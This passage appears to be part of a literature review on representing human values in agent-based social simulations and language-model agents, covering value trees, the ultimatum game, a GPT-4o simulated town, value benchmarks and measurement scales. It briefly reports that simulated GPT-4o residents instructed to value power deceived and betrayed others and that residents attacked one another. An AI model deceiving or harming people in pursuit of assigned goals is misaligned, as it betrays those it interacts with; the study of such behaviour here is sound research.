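ValueNet's only relation for importance records that people across cultures consider one value more important than another, which gives no information about the man himself. Another gap is how strongly a text expresses a value. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) observe in *VALUEFLOW* that evaluations of language models check whether a value is present but don't measure its intensity on a calibrated scale.

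The ontology by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can store an individual's priorities, but OWL could not always do the necessary arithmetic, such as combining importances across a taxonomy. In OWL, a fact that is missing from the graph may still be true, so a program can't conclude that two norms are compatible just because nobody has recorded a conflict between them. A developer would therefore need ordinary code to calculate scores and check that a set of norms is consistent.

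In 2024, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues described ontologies for value-aware AI as scarce, and left testing theirs in a simulated or real system to future work. Asprino, Lazzari and their colleagues tested ValueNet by measuring how well programs label text, so their results don't show whether an agent would choose better actions with the graph than with a short list of values and weights. An experiment could compare two versions of the home-care assistant that have the same scores and priorities, with only one using the graph. If both recommend the same plans, the graph may still be worth keeping for its explanations, provided the man and his carers find them useful.

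## How do agents in social simulations decide by their values?

An agent-based social simulation is a program in which many simulated people follow their own decision rules and affect each other. Researchers use it to study the combined result of their decisions, such as how many people in a fishing village end up working in its factory. Simulated people only have to behave as real people would, even if that means behaving badly, whereas the home-care assistant has to suggest good plans.

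Modellers give simulated agents values partly because values differ from person to person and change slowly. Heidari (2022), in *Agents with Social Norms and Values*, argues that simulated norms without underlying values react quickly to any change in the surroundings, whereas values let norms persist even if nobody punishes violations. Values also make the results easier to explain. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, point out that people explain their own behaviour with values and norms. An explanation such as "She rejected the offer because it was unfair" is easier to follow than a utility function.

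### Value trees in a fishing village

*Simulations with Values*, by Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, connects Schwartz's values to actions through value trees. The root of each tree is one of his ten values, the nodes below it are more concrete values, and the leaves are actions. In the paper's simulated fishing village, universalism leads through equality to donating money to the council, and tradition leads to the same action through "sustain village". Power and self-direction lead to donating nothing, through wealth and independence respectively.

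Modellers can give each person only part of a tree. In one example, two people both care about the environment, but one buys an electric car while the other takes public transport because of worries about the chemicals in the car's batteries.

These trees resemble Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies, but they end in actions rather than in conditions a program can check. A donation therefore counts towards equality even if the council spends it on the factory.

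Each value also has a threshold from 0 to 100, which represents its importance. The program keeps track of how satisfied the value currently is, like the water level in a tank. The level falls by 5 in every time step, and there are four steps in a month. As with the target levels in *No Pizza for You*, the agent tries to make up shortfalls, but here it acts on only one value at a time. It chooses the value with the highest priority:

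priority = (threshold − level) / threshold × 100

The printed selection formula picks the lowest priority instead, which contradicts the text and is presumably a slip.

An action raises the level of the value that motivated it by (100 − threshold) × σ, where σ reflects how much the action matters. It is 0.2 for donating or attending an event, 1 for the monthly choice of a job, and 2 for organising an event. Suppose a villager with the following thresholds and levels has to decide whether to donate:

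| Value | Threshold | Level | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 70 | 49 | 30 | Donate |
| Tradition | 50 | 40 | 20 | Donate |
| Self-direction | 50 | 45 | 10 | Keep the money |
| Power | 20 | 20 | 0 | Keep the money |

The villager donates to satisfy universalism, which gains (100 − 70) × 0.2 = 6 and loses 5, so its level rises to 50. Tradition gains nothing, because a donation raises only the value that prompted it. In the next step, tradition has the highest priority and the villager donates again. By then, the level for power has fallen to 10, half its threshold, so in the third step the villager keeps the money. This assumes that no job or event has raised any of the levels. A less important value can therefore determine a decision, but less often.

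The model is designed to make important values hard to satisfy. With a threshold of 80 for power, keeping the money adds only 4, less than the 5 lost each step, so the villager also needs a powerful job or a commercial event to organise. At a threshold of 100, the formula adds nothing, so the agent can never satisfy its most important value.

### Rules from Schwartz's circle

Heidari and colleagues use two rules to keep an agent's thresholds consistent with Schwartz's circle. The first limits the difference between two values' thresholds to 20 for each step between them on the circle, so neighbours such as universalism and self-direction can differ by at most 20. The second requires the thresholds of opposite values to add up to between 90 and 110. If universalism is at 70, power must be between 20 and 40. Modellers can change the 20 in the first rule, which also changes the range in the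 second.

The second rule excludes anyone who cares a lot about both power and universalism. Like the similar restriction in *No Pizza for You*, it goes beyond what Schwartz's data show.

A threshold of 0 switches a value off, and its opposite then needs a threshold of at least 50. The fishing village uses only four values and switches off the other six. The first rule presumably applies only to the values in use, because otherwise it would forbid a threshold of 80 for power, whose neighbours are at 0.

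### Who goes fishing?

Heidari and colleagues ran the village for 1,000 steps, or about 21 years, with two sets of thresholds. One set had power at 80 and universalism at 30, and the other had power at 20 and universalism at 70. Tradition and self-direction were at 50 in both.

The village that prized universalism almost always had a captain and as many fishers as it could employ, since both jobs count towards universalism. Their catch kept the factory busy. The remaining workers kept switching between the factory, which satisfies tradition, and a company outside the village, which satisfies self-direction.

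The village whose residents valued power highly had fewer fishers. With less fish to process, the factory offered fewer jobs, and more people worked outside the village than in the factory. Villagers also organised as many commercial events as the rules allowed. The paper reports these results in words and charts but doesn't give average numbers of workers.

The difference in the number of fishers follows almost directly from the trees, because the modelers put fishing under universalism. The shift to outside work is more informative, and is the kind of indirect result that justifies running a simulation. It came from the effect of the catch on factory jobs. The thresholds for tradition and self-direction can't explain it, because those values mattered equally in both villages.

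Nobody compared either village with a real one. Heidari and colleagues consider a qualitative model valid if it reproduces expected relations, such as less harm to the environment when people care more about universalism. Their village might fail this test. The agents who love nature become fishers, so more concern for nature means more fishing, and the published charts don't show the effect on the fish.

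The researchers also note that values play an explicit role mainly in large decisions, such as changing jobs or moving house, while goals and norms govern everyday behaviour. Choosing a job is closer to a large decision of this kind than deciding four times a month whether to donate.

### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

Mercuur and colleagues tested simulated people against real ones in the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people sometimes reject offers as high as 40% of the sum.

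The human data, 5,950 demands and replies, came from five of the six studies in an earlier meta-analysis. A typical experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who kept their roles but met a different partner in each round. With the sum set to 1,000, proposers demanded 562 on average in the first round, and responders accepted 81% of the demands. Over ten rounds, demands rose slightly, while the acceptance rate fell slightly and then recovered.

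Mercuur and colleagues compared four kinds of simulated players. The first pursues only money and learns by trial and error. It keeps a score for each possible demand, adds whatever it earns to the score of the demand it made, and chooses high-scoring demands more often. Responders use the same method to learn the highest demand to accept.

The second kind has two values, wealth and fairness. If a player receives an amount r, the satisfaction of each value is:

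wealth = r / 1000

fairness = 1 − |500 − r| / 500

A proposer who gets 600 scores 0.6 on wealth and 0.8 on fairness, and the responder who gets the other 400 scores 0.4 and 0.8. Rejecting the offer scores 0 on wealth and 1 on fairness. The importances of the two values always add up to 2, so a player who cares more about wealth cares less about fairness.

Mercuur and colleagues considered three ways of combining the values of wealth and fairness. A weighted sum would make every proposer demand either exactly half of the money or all of it. Above half, each extra unit adds a fixed amount for wealth and subtracts a fixed amount for fairness, so if one more unit is worth taking, all of them are. Human demands are more spread out, so the researchers chose a formula that divides each value's importance by its satisfaction and treats the result as a penalty. The penalty rises faster the more a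 value is neglected, which leads to compromises between half and all of the money.

Players of the third kind follow norms they infer from their partners' behaviour. A responder accepts any demand up to the average they have seen. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand a partner has rejected and the highest a partner has accepted. The fourth simulation mixes players who always follow their values with players who always follow norms.

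For the first round, the researchers let the simulated players practise until their behaviour settled. For rounds 2 to 10, they started the simulations from the human results in round 1. The table compares the simulations with the 95% confidence intervals for the human averages, which in the first round were 547 to 576 for demands and 0.76 to 0.85 for acceptance.

| Players | First-round demand | First-round acceptance | Rounds 2 to 10 |
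|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | 551 (inside) | 0.60 (outside) | Outside for both |
| Values | 561 (inside) | 0.82 (inside) | Behaviour never changes |
| Norms | 494 (outside) | 0.50 (outside) | Demands inside in almost every round, acceptance outside |
| Values and norms | Inside if up to half follow norms | Inside only if very few follow norms | Mostly inside if about 10 of 32 follow norms |

The players who follow norms reject far too many demands. After one round, each responder treats the only demand they have seen as the upper limit. About half of the next demands exceed it, so acceptance falls to roughly 50%.

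The close match for the value-based players is less impressive than it looks, because Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of the average and spread of the difference in importance between wealth and fairness, and reported the one closest to the human results. The match shows that two values can produce typical human behaviour, but not that the real players' values were distributed this way, since the comparison did not include measurements of those values. The players who care only about money had just one adjustable parameter, but no setting of it brought both their demands and their acceptance rate close to the human averages.

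Adding norms to values doesn't improve the fit in the first round. In later rounds, Mercuur and colleagues rule out players with only values because their behaviour never changes. But human behaviour changed only slightly, so an unchanging average might also have stayed within many of the intervals. No single mixed population matches all the human results, and none reproduces the rise in acceptance after round 5.

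### Asylum seekers in the Netherlands

*A value sensitive ABM of the refugee crisis in the Netherlands* (2019) describes an agent-based model (ABM) meant to help organisations see how their decisions affect asylum seekers. The agents are the asylum seekers, the immigration service, the agency that houses them, and aid organisations. Each agent has a threshold and a current level for each of Schwartz's four higher-order groups of values, and the levels fall over time, as in the fishing village.

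Asylum seekers raise these levels through activities. Work and study serve self-enhancement, football serves openness to change, volunteering serves self-transcendence, and language classes serve conservation. The organisations also act on their values. For example, an immigration service that needs to satisfy conservation demands better documents. The model defines an asylum seeker's wellbeing as 100 minus the average shortfall across the four groups.

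Wellbeing was only about 20% when there was no aid organisation, or when its activities did not appeal to asylum seekers. Appealing activities were enough to avoid this outcome, even if the organisers didn't know which values were least satisfied. Wellbeing reached about 80% only when the organisers also had that knowledge, public opinion was very favourable at the start, and the organisations put self-transcendence and openness to change before their opposites. According to the 2019 paper, the conditions for one best outcome come at the expense of another.

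Aid organisations matter in the model at least partly because of the activities it includes. Only people with a residence permit can take language classes, and volunteering requires an aid organisation. Without an aid organisation, someone still waiting for a decision cannot satisfy the values of conservation or self-transcendence, however good the housing is.

The model is an illustration. Its thresholds for asylum seekers are random numbers, and although experts judged whether its behaviour was plausible, nobody fitted it to measurements of wellbeing. The recommendation drawn from it, to offer activities that people want to attend, is sensible, but an aid worker could probably have made it without a simulation.

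### Values and economic output

The model in *A Matter of Values* (Czupryna and Schaff, 2024) relies much more on data. Its agents have the values, education and working hours of 22,125 respondents to the European Social Survey in 26 countries. In each step, agents either start a joint project or put their effort into a neighbour's. Participants share each project's output in proportion to their effort.

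Values affect how likely agents are to start a project, how often they switch projects and how far away they look for one. The survey results determined how the groups of values were ranked on each effect. For example, respondents who scored high on self-enhancement were more likely to supervise more than ten people, so self-enhancement increases agents' likelihood of starting a project more than any other group of values.

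Each of the four groups of values has its own probability of starting a project, and an agent uses a weighted average of these probabilities. Czupryna and Schaff tried four ways of setting the weights. The one that fit best used only the order in which an agent ranks the groups, giving each group half the weight of the one above it. In the fitted model, agents who rank self-enhancement first, followed by openness to change, conservation and self-transcendence, start a project about 14% of the time. Agents with the reverse order do so about 8% of the time. The method that fit worst was based on Schwartz's circle and reduced a group's weight when the opposite group was also important.

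The researchers fitted the model to the correlations between values and pay within each country, with an average error of 0.052. These correlations are weak, and the published figures imply that predicting zero for all of them would give an average error of 0.074. A much simpler model, which uses one fixed number for each of the four groups of values in every country, would fit these correlations about as well, with an average error of 0.051.

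The country-level results are a better test because the researchers didn't use them to fit the model. Simulated output had a correlation of 0.40 with real output per worker. Again, a simpler predictor did better, as a country's average conservation score alone had a correlation of −0.50 with its output.

The simulation is more useful for explaining why, in the survey, people who value self-enhancement tend to earn slightly more, yet countries where these values are more important tend to produce less. It reproduces both patterns and suggests that self-enhancement reduces cooperation.

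The model does less well with conservation. When Czupryna and Schaff made conservation more important to every agent and changed nothing else, output rose, whereas real countries that value conservation more produce less. They suspect that education explains the mismatch, because people who value conservation tend to be less educated and the experiment left the agents' education unchanged. They also acknowledge that higher incomes may change people's values, while in the model values affect income but income doesn't affect values.

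### Models in which values change

The agents in these simulations keep the same thresholds or priorities throughout. But in Bart de Bruin's model, from CoMSES Net's *Dynamic Value-based Cognitive Architectures*, persuasion and life events can change how an agent ranks Schwartz's values, and the agent's personality traits determine how strongly it is affected.

de Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, go further and let values appear and disappear. They observe that Schwartz's theory has no room for this, because it treats the ten values as universal and allows only their priorities to change. Their model instead follows the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey and treats values as tools that help a society recognise and solve moral problems. The values belong to the society as a whole, not to individuals.

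In one example, a society that values safety and reliability produces energy from coal. At first nobody sees the pollution as a moral problem, because none of the society's values draw attention to it. Once the damage becomes severe enough, people notice it anyway and sustainability emerges as a value. Coal may then become unacceptable, and the society may develop wind power, which can create problems with noise or the landscape.

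A society in the model can respond to a problem by making a value more important, temporarily or permanently, or by inventing a technology. A value disappears if the problems it addresses have not occurred for some time. De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model 7,168 times, varying six settings such as openness to change and how quickly a society forgets unused values.

Societies that forgot values quickly mostly noticed problems only once they were severe. Open societies had fewer recognised problems at any one time but created more new ones. Sudden, large changes in values were more common after big shocks to a society's needs, and societies often had only two values just before such a change.

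The results did not confirm one of the researchers' predictions, that societies would get stuck with unacceptable technologies when values changed and innovation was low. Low innovation did lead to many short episodes like this when societies changed their values temporarily, but several longer ones occurred in societies that innovated a lot and changed their values permanently.

The unexpected result suggests that the model's output is not just its assumptions restated. Other results are less surprising. For example, forgetful societies were bound to notice problems late, because agents can notice a mild problem only if their society already has the right value. De Wildt and van de Poel acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from the theory or from their other modelling choices. They did not compare the results with real data, so the model shows what the theory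 could explain but not whether societies change in this way.

### Who decides which action serves which value?

In *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024) classify eight models from a journal special section they edited, including de Wildt and van de Poel's. Three models used the European Social Survey for calibration, one used interviews, and four had no empirical data on values. The editors classify four models as illustrations, three as theoretical explorations and one as an analogy, and none as intended for prediction.

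Even when a model uses measured values, someone must decide which actions serve them. In the fishing village simulation, being unemployed satisfies tradition, which many villagers would find odd. Donating also satisfies it, because it sustains the village. If the modellers had decided that tradition means providing for one's own family first, the villager who donated for the sake of tradition would have kept the money, even with the same thresholds.

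People who know a setting well can disagree about these links. At a presentation of the refugee model to organisations that work with asylum seekers, some participants argued that language classes belong under self-enhancement instead of conservation. With that change, language classes would no longer have satisfied conservation, so people with a residence permit would have depended on aid organisations for that value too. This would have made those organisations look even more important.

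Czupryna and Schaff reduce this problem by using survey data to estimate how values relate to behaviour, but they still had to choose what to measure. They had no direct data on willingness to change jobs, so they used whether someone had worked abroad for more than six months. They admit that their approach is "to a certain extent, subjective".

None of these studies shows how much the results would change if someone else had linked the values to actions. Heidari and colleagues varied the thresholds but kept the same trees, and Czupryna and Schaff varied the strength of each effect but not the order of the effects. The link from values to actions can matter as much as the values themselves. The clearest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, where changing only the formula that combines wealth and fairness makes agents demand either half or everything instead of a range of moderate amounts.

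This is a particular concern when policymakers use a simulation. Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues warn that models can become "black box" tools that inform decisions while people ignore the models' assumptions. The refugee model has a website where users choose actions for each organisation and see wellbeing and public opinion as two percentages. At the developers' meeting, participants could not tell how the model calculated the public opinion figures.

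A fairly easy test would be to have several groups of residents or experts draw the value trees independently, as two groups did for the value lists in Axies, and to run the simulation with each version. If more people work outside the fishing village in every version when power matters more, the result probably doesn't depend on one modeller's idea of tradition. Simulations that use language models to choose actions don't need hand-drawn trees, but the links between values and actions are then harder to inspect.

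## How are values represented in agents built on language models?

The modellers of the fishing village had to decide which actions serve tradition. If a language model chooses the villagers' actions, nobody has to specify this by hand, because the model has already learned what people associate with the word "tradition". The designer still has to give each villager values, and there are three main ways to do this.

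| Method | What the designer supplies | What gives the value word its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence such as "You prioritize Benevolence" | The language model's interpretation of the sentence |
| Profile | A number for each value | A separate module that scores how well actions fit the values |
| Training | Examples or rewards | The people or software that chose the examples or calculated the rewards |

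An instruction is the easiest representation to write and change, but it supplies only a value and a rough indication of its importance. The model has to infer the value's grounding each time it acts.

Training can also hide how value terms are grounded. In VISA, which rewrites a language model's answers to express chosen values, part of the training reward comes from a detector that learned to recognise values from GPT-4o's labels, so "benevolence" means roughly what GPT-4o labelled as benevolence. Training can also change values by accident. When Chen and colleagues trained three models on mathematics, medicine and law, the values expressed in their answers shifted noticeably. VISA avoids this by leaving the main model unchanged and training a separate rewriter, but it only edits text and doesn't choose actions.

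### A town of 25 residents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town of 25 residents, each controlled by GPT-4o and given values through instructions. Every day, residents can choose a factory to work in, explore the town, pay to add a new resident, or do nothing. They can also send messages, give money away, attack someone, or propose that their factory take over another. Living costs about 1 unit of money a day, and anyone who can't pay disappears from the town.

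The town is poor by design. A factory with n workers produces:

output = capacity / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

The three factories have a total capacity of 25. If the residents spread out evenly, the factories produce about 17 units a day, but the residents need 25. One merged factory with all 25 workers would produce almost enough.

GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions for each of Schwartz's ten values, one for residents who hold the value and one for residents "without" it. The "without" descriptions assign a different attitude instead of just omitting the value. They describe residents without benevolence as indifferent to others' needs, and residents without power as valuing equality and fairness, which is closer to universalism.

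To check that the descriptions worked, the researchers gave the model value questionnaires outside the simulation. The table shows some of its average scores on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Value | No instruction | Told to hold it | Told to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Conformity | 4.82 | 5.97 | 1.14 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |

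The instructions clearly changed the answers about the intended value. The researchers also checked whether related values moved as Schwartz's circle predicts, for example whether power fell when universalism rose. Between 47% and 51% of them did, depending on the model and questionnaire. The researchers call this high, but random movement up or down would match the predictions about as often.

In the simulation, the population quickly collapsed when all the residents rejected benevolence or security. It stayed low when they all valued power or stimulation. Rejecting tradition produced a brief boom, and conformity made almost no difference.

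The researchers also estimated how far the town's stable population was above the level at which it tends to collapse. Without any value instructions, the gap was 19 residents. It shrank to 5.4 when half the residents rejected benevolence and to 11.2 when half rejected power, but grew to 21.4 when half rejected tradition. Rejecting power may have made the town fragile because residents resisted hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand.

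GPT-5 then searched the simulation's records for behaviour such as deception. Valuing power correlated at 0.87 with both betrayal and deception. Less predictably, valuing benevolence correlated at 0.79 with flattery, and valuing tradition correlated at 0.93 with cooperation.

The result for benevolence follows fairly directly from the rules. A successful attack removes the victim and gives the attacker all their money, while a failed one carries no penalty. Residents who don't care about others therefore have a strong incentive to attack, and each success reduces the population. The attacks are also not entirely spontaneous, because the instructions for writing messages include "Join me to attack" as an example. The boom without tradition is harder to explain from the rules.

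Each condition had only three runs, but another model, from Mistral, showed similar patterns, and the benevolence result also held in a town of 100. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a town with plenty of resources or strong institutions might behave differently.

### Scoring actions with a profile

A numeric profile can make the link between values and actions easier to inspect. Berga (2026), in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, describes software for virtual worlds in which a language model proposes actions and a separate module scores them. Each agent has ten weights, w₁ to w₁₀, one for each of Schwartz's values, which add up to 1. The score of an action a is:

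M(a) = γ(a) × (w₁δ₁(a) + … + w₁₀δ₁₀(a))

Here δₖ(a) rates from 0 to 1 how well action a satisfies value k, so these ten numbers ground the values in actions. The factor γ(a), also from 0 to 1, lowers the score of actions, such as greedy ones, that violate core values.

Suppose an agent weights power at 0.5, benevolence at 0.3 and security at 0.2. Hoarding resources satisfies these values to degrees of 0.8, 0 and 0.7, and sharing satisfies them to 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. With no penalty, hoarding scores 0.54 and sharing 0.40, so the agent hoards. If the developer penalizes hoarding as greedy by setting its γ to 0.5, hoarding's score falls to 0.27 and the agent shares, even though its value profile still gives power the most weight.

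Because δ can't be negative, an action that harms a value gets the same score for that value as an unrelated action. For example, attacking someone and spending an afternoon idle could both score 0 for benevolence.

The formula for the agent's final choice also includes terms for social rules, suspected deception and the agent's contribution to the group. As printed, the deception term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which one the agent chooses. Berga's abstract presents design principles and software but reports no experiment, so the formula is best treated as a proposal.

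### The Context-Value-Action architecture

In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a module to score actions, since nobody can fill in ten scores by hand for every sentence an agent might write. They want to correct language models' tendency to exaggerate the values they are given.

Their first example is an IT worker who feels groggy after a day of debugging and a heavy burger. GPT-4o played this person with a score of 0.9 for self-direction and varying scores for hedonism, and chose between the gym, a late meal, sleep and a bar. In 100 trials, it almost always chose the gym when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and chose it 93% of the time at 0.6. The researchers consider this unrealistic, although they didn't ask any real IT workers.

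The proposed agent works in five steps:

1. Software estimates a person's profile from their past behaviour, with a number from −1 to 1 for each of Schwartz's ten values.
2. The agent receives this profile, the current situation and relevant memories.
3. A language model trained on real people's behaviour proposes several actions.
4. A separate "verifier" uses the situation to decide how much each value in the profile counts, then scores every proposal.
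5. The agent performs the action with the highest score.

The fourth step represents the activation of values. After an exhausting day, for example, hedonism might count more than self-direction.

To train the verifier, the researchers had the language model write five possible actions for each situation and ranked them by how closely their wording resembled what the person had done. The verifier learned to score the most similar action above the least similar one. Nobody labelled actions as hedonistic or benevolent, so a high score means the action resembles what a person with this profile would do, which isn't quite the same as fulfilling the person's values.

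Some evidence suggests that the verifier also learned relations between values. After training, the order of its internal representations matched Schwartz's circle with a score of 0.75 out of 1, up from 0.48. This test excluded power and security because their measurements were unstable.

The data contains about 1.1 million entries from 15,571 users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit. The researchers held out 10% of the users for testing and compared their system with several others. The role-play agent imitates a user based on their history. The reasoning agent also receives the user's values, and in each round it generates two more actions and keeps whichever it judges most consistent with those values. Both agents use GPT-4o-mini, while the trained systems use the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

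| Agent | Correct star rating | Correct attitude in comments | Correct next place | Spread of values compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | +10% |
| Reasoning, no extra rounds | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.04 | +7% |
| Reasoning, four rounds | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.02 | −41% |
| Trained, no verifier | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.23 | +28% |
| Full system | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.32 | +1% |

The full system did best on all of these measures, but not on review sentiment, where it scored 0.36 and the reasoning agent scored 0.38. Training accounts for most of the advantage in predicting attitudes. The verifier helped more with predicting the next place someone visits.

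More reasoning made the simulated people more alike. After eight rounds, their values were only about half as spread out as those of real people. Their average values also became more extreme, but only by about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the loss of diversity is the clearer result.

Averaging the spread across values can hide large errors. The role-play agents were only slightly too varied on average, but they had two and a half times the human spread for achievement and a quarter of it for benevolence. The paper doesn't report the spread for each value in the full system, so its near-perfect average may also combine values that vary too much with values that vary too little.

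### Measuring values in actions

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the values that agents show when they carry out tasks. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task involves an unstated conflict between two values, so the agent reveals its priorities through what it looks at and does.

For both values in a task, there is a list of behaviours that would express them. A language model reads the record of the agent's actions and gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points. The agent's score for the value is:

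score = 10 × (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (2 × (w₁ + … + wₙ))

Each y is an item's points and each w is its weight. If three items have weights of 2, 1 and 1 and receive 2, 1 and 0 points, the score is 6.25. To rank the values, the researchers record which value scores higher in each task and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The model gives each value a strength θ, and the probability that value v beats value u is θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ).

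Psychologists reviewed the tasks and scoring lists, but DeepSeek V3.2, which wrote the lists and judged the agents, was also one of the 14 models tested. The 332 "values" include personality traits such as conscientiousness and attitudes such as discomfort with ambiguity, which are not values in the usual sense.

On Schwartz's values, the models on average scored highest for security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49), and lowest for hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23). On another list, 13 of the 14 ranked privacy last or second to last. The researchers conclude that the models have strikingly similar values, partly because their average scores on each list are close together. But each task sets two values against each other, so a high score for one probably tends to come with a low score for the other, which would keep the averages similar. The scores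 for individual values vary much more, as the results for Moral Foundations Theory show:

| Value | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 6.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Care | 3.2 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Fairness | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Authority | 2.1 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Purity | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.4 |

An agent's values also depended on its harness, the software that connects a language model to tools and runs it step by step. In tests of three models in four harnesses, the same model's score for a value varied by more than 1 point between harnesses in 74% of the comparisons, and by more than 2 in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of Schwartz's ten values in a basic harness and second in one called OpenClaw. The effects also differed between models, as when Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, made GPT-5.4 less closed-minded but Kimi K2.5 more closed-minded.

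Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each value has only about 26 tasks on average. Even so, a value profile measured in one harness may not hold in another.

### Stable conduct or caricature?

The residents of the simulated town often sound like caricatures. One who valued tradition gave a gift to "uphold heritage", and one who rejected it thought "Innovation calls!" before considering a factory merger. The town has no customs or religion that could count as tradition, so the model had to invent a use for the word. The questionnaire scores are also extreme, with averages close to 6 or 1 for every value. Although the paper says the residents act without explicit role-play, the prompt instructs them to stay fully in character.

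The loss of diversity among agents that reason about their values is better evidence of caricature because it comes from a comparison with real people. These experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may exaggerate less. Describing a person's values in moderate terms and removing the instruction to stay in character might also reduce exaggeration, but the town experiment didn't test this.

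There is also evidence that assigned values can guide behaviour in a more controlled way. Dong and colleagues asked three agents to adopt an order of five moral values that differed greatly from their own. With an instruction in the prompt, the agents put an average of 1.3 values in the correct position, barely above the 1 expected from a random order. With a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, the average was 3.7, and GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole order. This comparison favours skills, because the researchers used the best of three harnesses for each agent but tested prompts only in the basic one. It still shows that written instructions can make an agent follow an order of priorities rather than just exaggerate one value.

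None of this shows that the values last. The town's residents remember only the past three days, but they receive the description of their values again at every step, and these reminders may be why their behaviour is consistent. Researchers could test stability by giving an agent its values once, then checking whether it still follows them after a long series of unrelated tasks.

### Do questionnaire answers predict actions?

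Dong and colleagues compared four models' answers to multiple-choice questions with their actions in tasks based on the same items, and found that the answers and actions implied very different rankings of values. They also proved a theorem about this gap, but it establishes little more than that two ways of measuring values always agree only if they always produce the same evidence, and it doesn't show how large the gap is in practice.

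Benevolence seems to illustrate the gap between questionnaire answers and actions. Without instructions, GPT-4o gave it the second-highest score of Schwartz's ten values in the questionnaire, but it was one of the lowest-scoring values for the 14 newer models when they acted. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and scales differ. An agent focused on finishing its task might also miss opportunities to help people that would be obvious in a questionnaire.

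In the town experiment, residents' questionnaire answers predicted the direction in which their behavior changed, but not the effect on the town. Residents told to value benevolence scored it highly in the questionnaire and shared more in the simulation. The instructions moved conformity scores almost from one end of the scale to the other, yet the population hardly changed.

People's questionnaire answers also predict their behavior imperfectly, but a person usually answers with the same memory and habits they have in daily life. A language model may answer without the tools, memory and instructions it will have as an agent. Before relying on the home-care assistant, its designers should therefore test it on realistic choices between safety and autonomy, in the same harness it will use with the older man.

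## Is the importance of a value a rank or a quantity?

Tests like these may show that the older man puts safety before autonomy. But many of the agents described so far multiply each value's importance by its satisfaction degree and add up the results, so their developers have to turn this ranking into numbers. The numbers they choose can change the decision.

Suppose a care service ranks care above autonomy and autonomy above efficiency. Option A promotes only care, while option B promotes autonomy and efficiency. Two sets of weights that both fit this ranking lead to opposite choices:

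| Weights for care, autonomy and efficiency | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 5, 4, 3 | 5 | 7 | B |

Option A wins if care weighs more than autonomy and efficiency combined. The ranking doesn't determine whether it does, so whoever sets the weights decides which option wins.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard account of what numbers can represent comes from Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). A British committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members still disagreed about what "measurement" meant. Stevens defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by the ways their numbers can be changed without losing information.

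| Scale | Example | Permitted changes | What the numbers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that keep the order | Which is greater |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Also how differences compare |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also how many times greater |

A conclusion is therefore meaningful only if it stays true under every change that the scale permits. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. But 20°C is not meaningfully "twice as warm" as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes this rule for statistics, but it applies equally to an agent's choice.

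Suppose option A serves one value with weight 4, and option B serves two values with weights 2 and 1. Adding the weights favors A by 4 to 3. If the weights are ordinal, they can be replaced with 5, 4 and 3, which keeps their order but makes B win by 7 to 5. If they are on an interval scale, 3 can be added to each weight, and B wins by 9 to 7 because the extra 3 counts once for A and twice for B. Only multiplying every weight by the same positive number is sure to preserve the choice. Weights in a sum like this therefore have to be on a ratio scale, where zero means that a value doesn't matter at all.

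Satisfaction degrees need only an interval scale, because adding 0.1 to every option's degree for care raises all the totals equally and so leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

A ranking can still settle many choices. If care ranks first, and option A promotes care while option B promotes only autonomy, every set of positive weights that fits the ranking selects A. With three values, and ignoring any that both options promote, the only choice left open is between care alone and autonomy and efficiency together. A program could recognise this case and ask the user or, if nobody is available, at least report how much depends on the weights. Three quarters of the positive weight combinations that add up to 1 and fit the ranking favour the option that promotes care. That figure is only a rough guide, since it treats every combination as equally plausible.

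### What do survey answers measure?

Respondents to Schwartz's questionnaires give ratings instead of a ranking, so designers may hope to get better weights from their answers. The answers are at least ordinal, since "like me" clearly indicates more similarity than "somewhat like me". It is less clear whether the steps between answers are equal, which averaging assumes.

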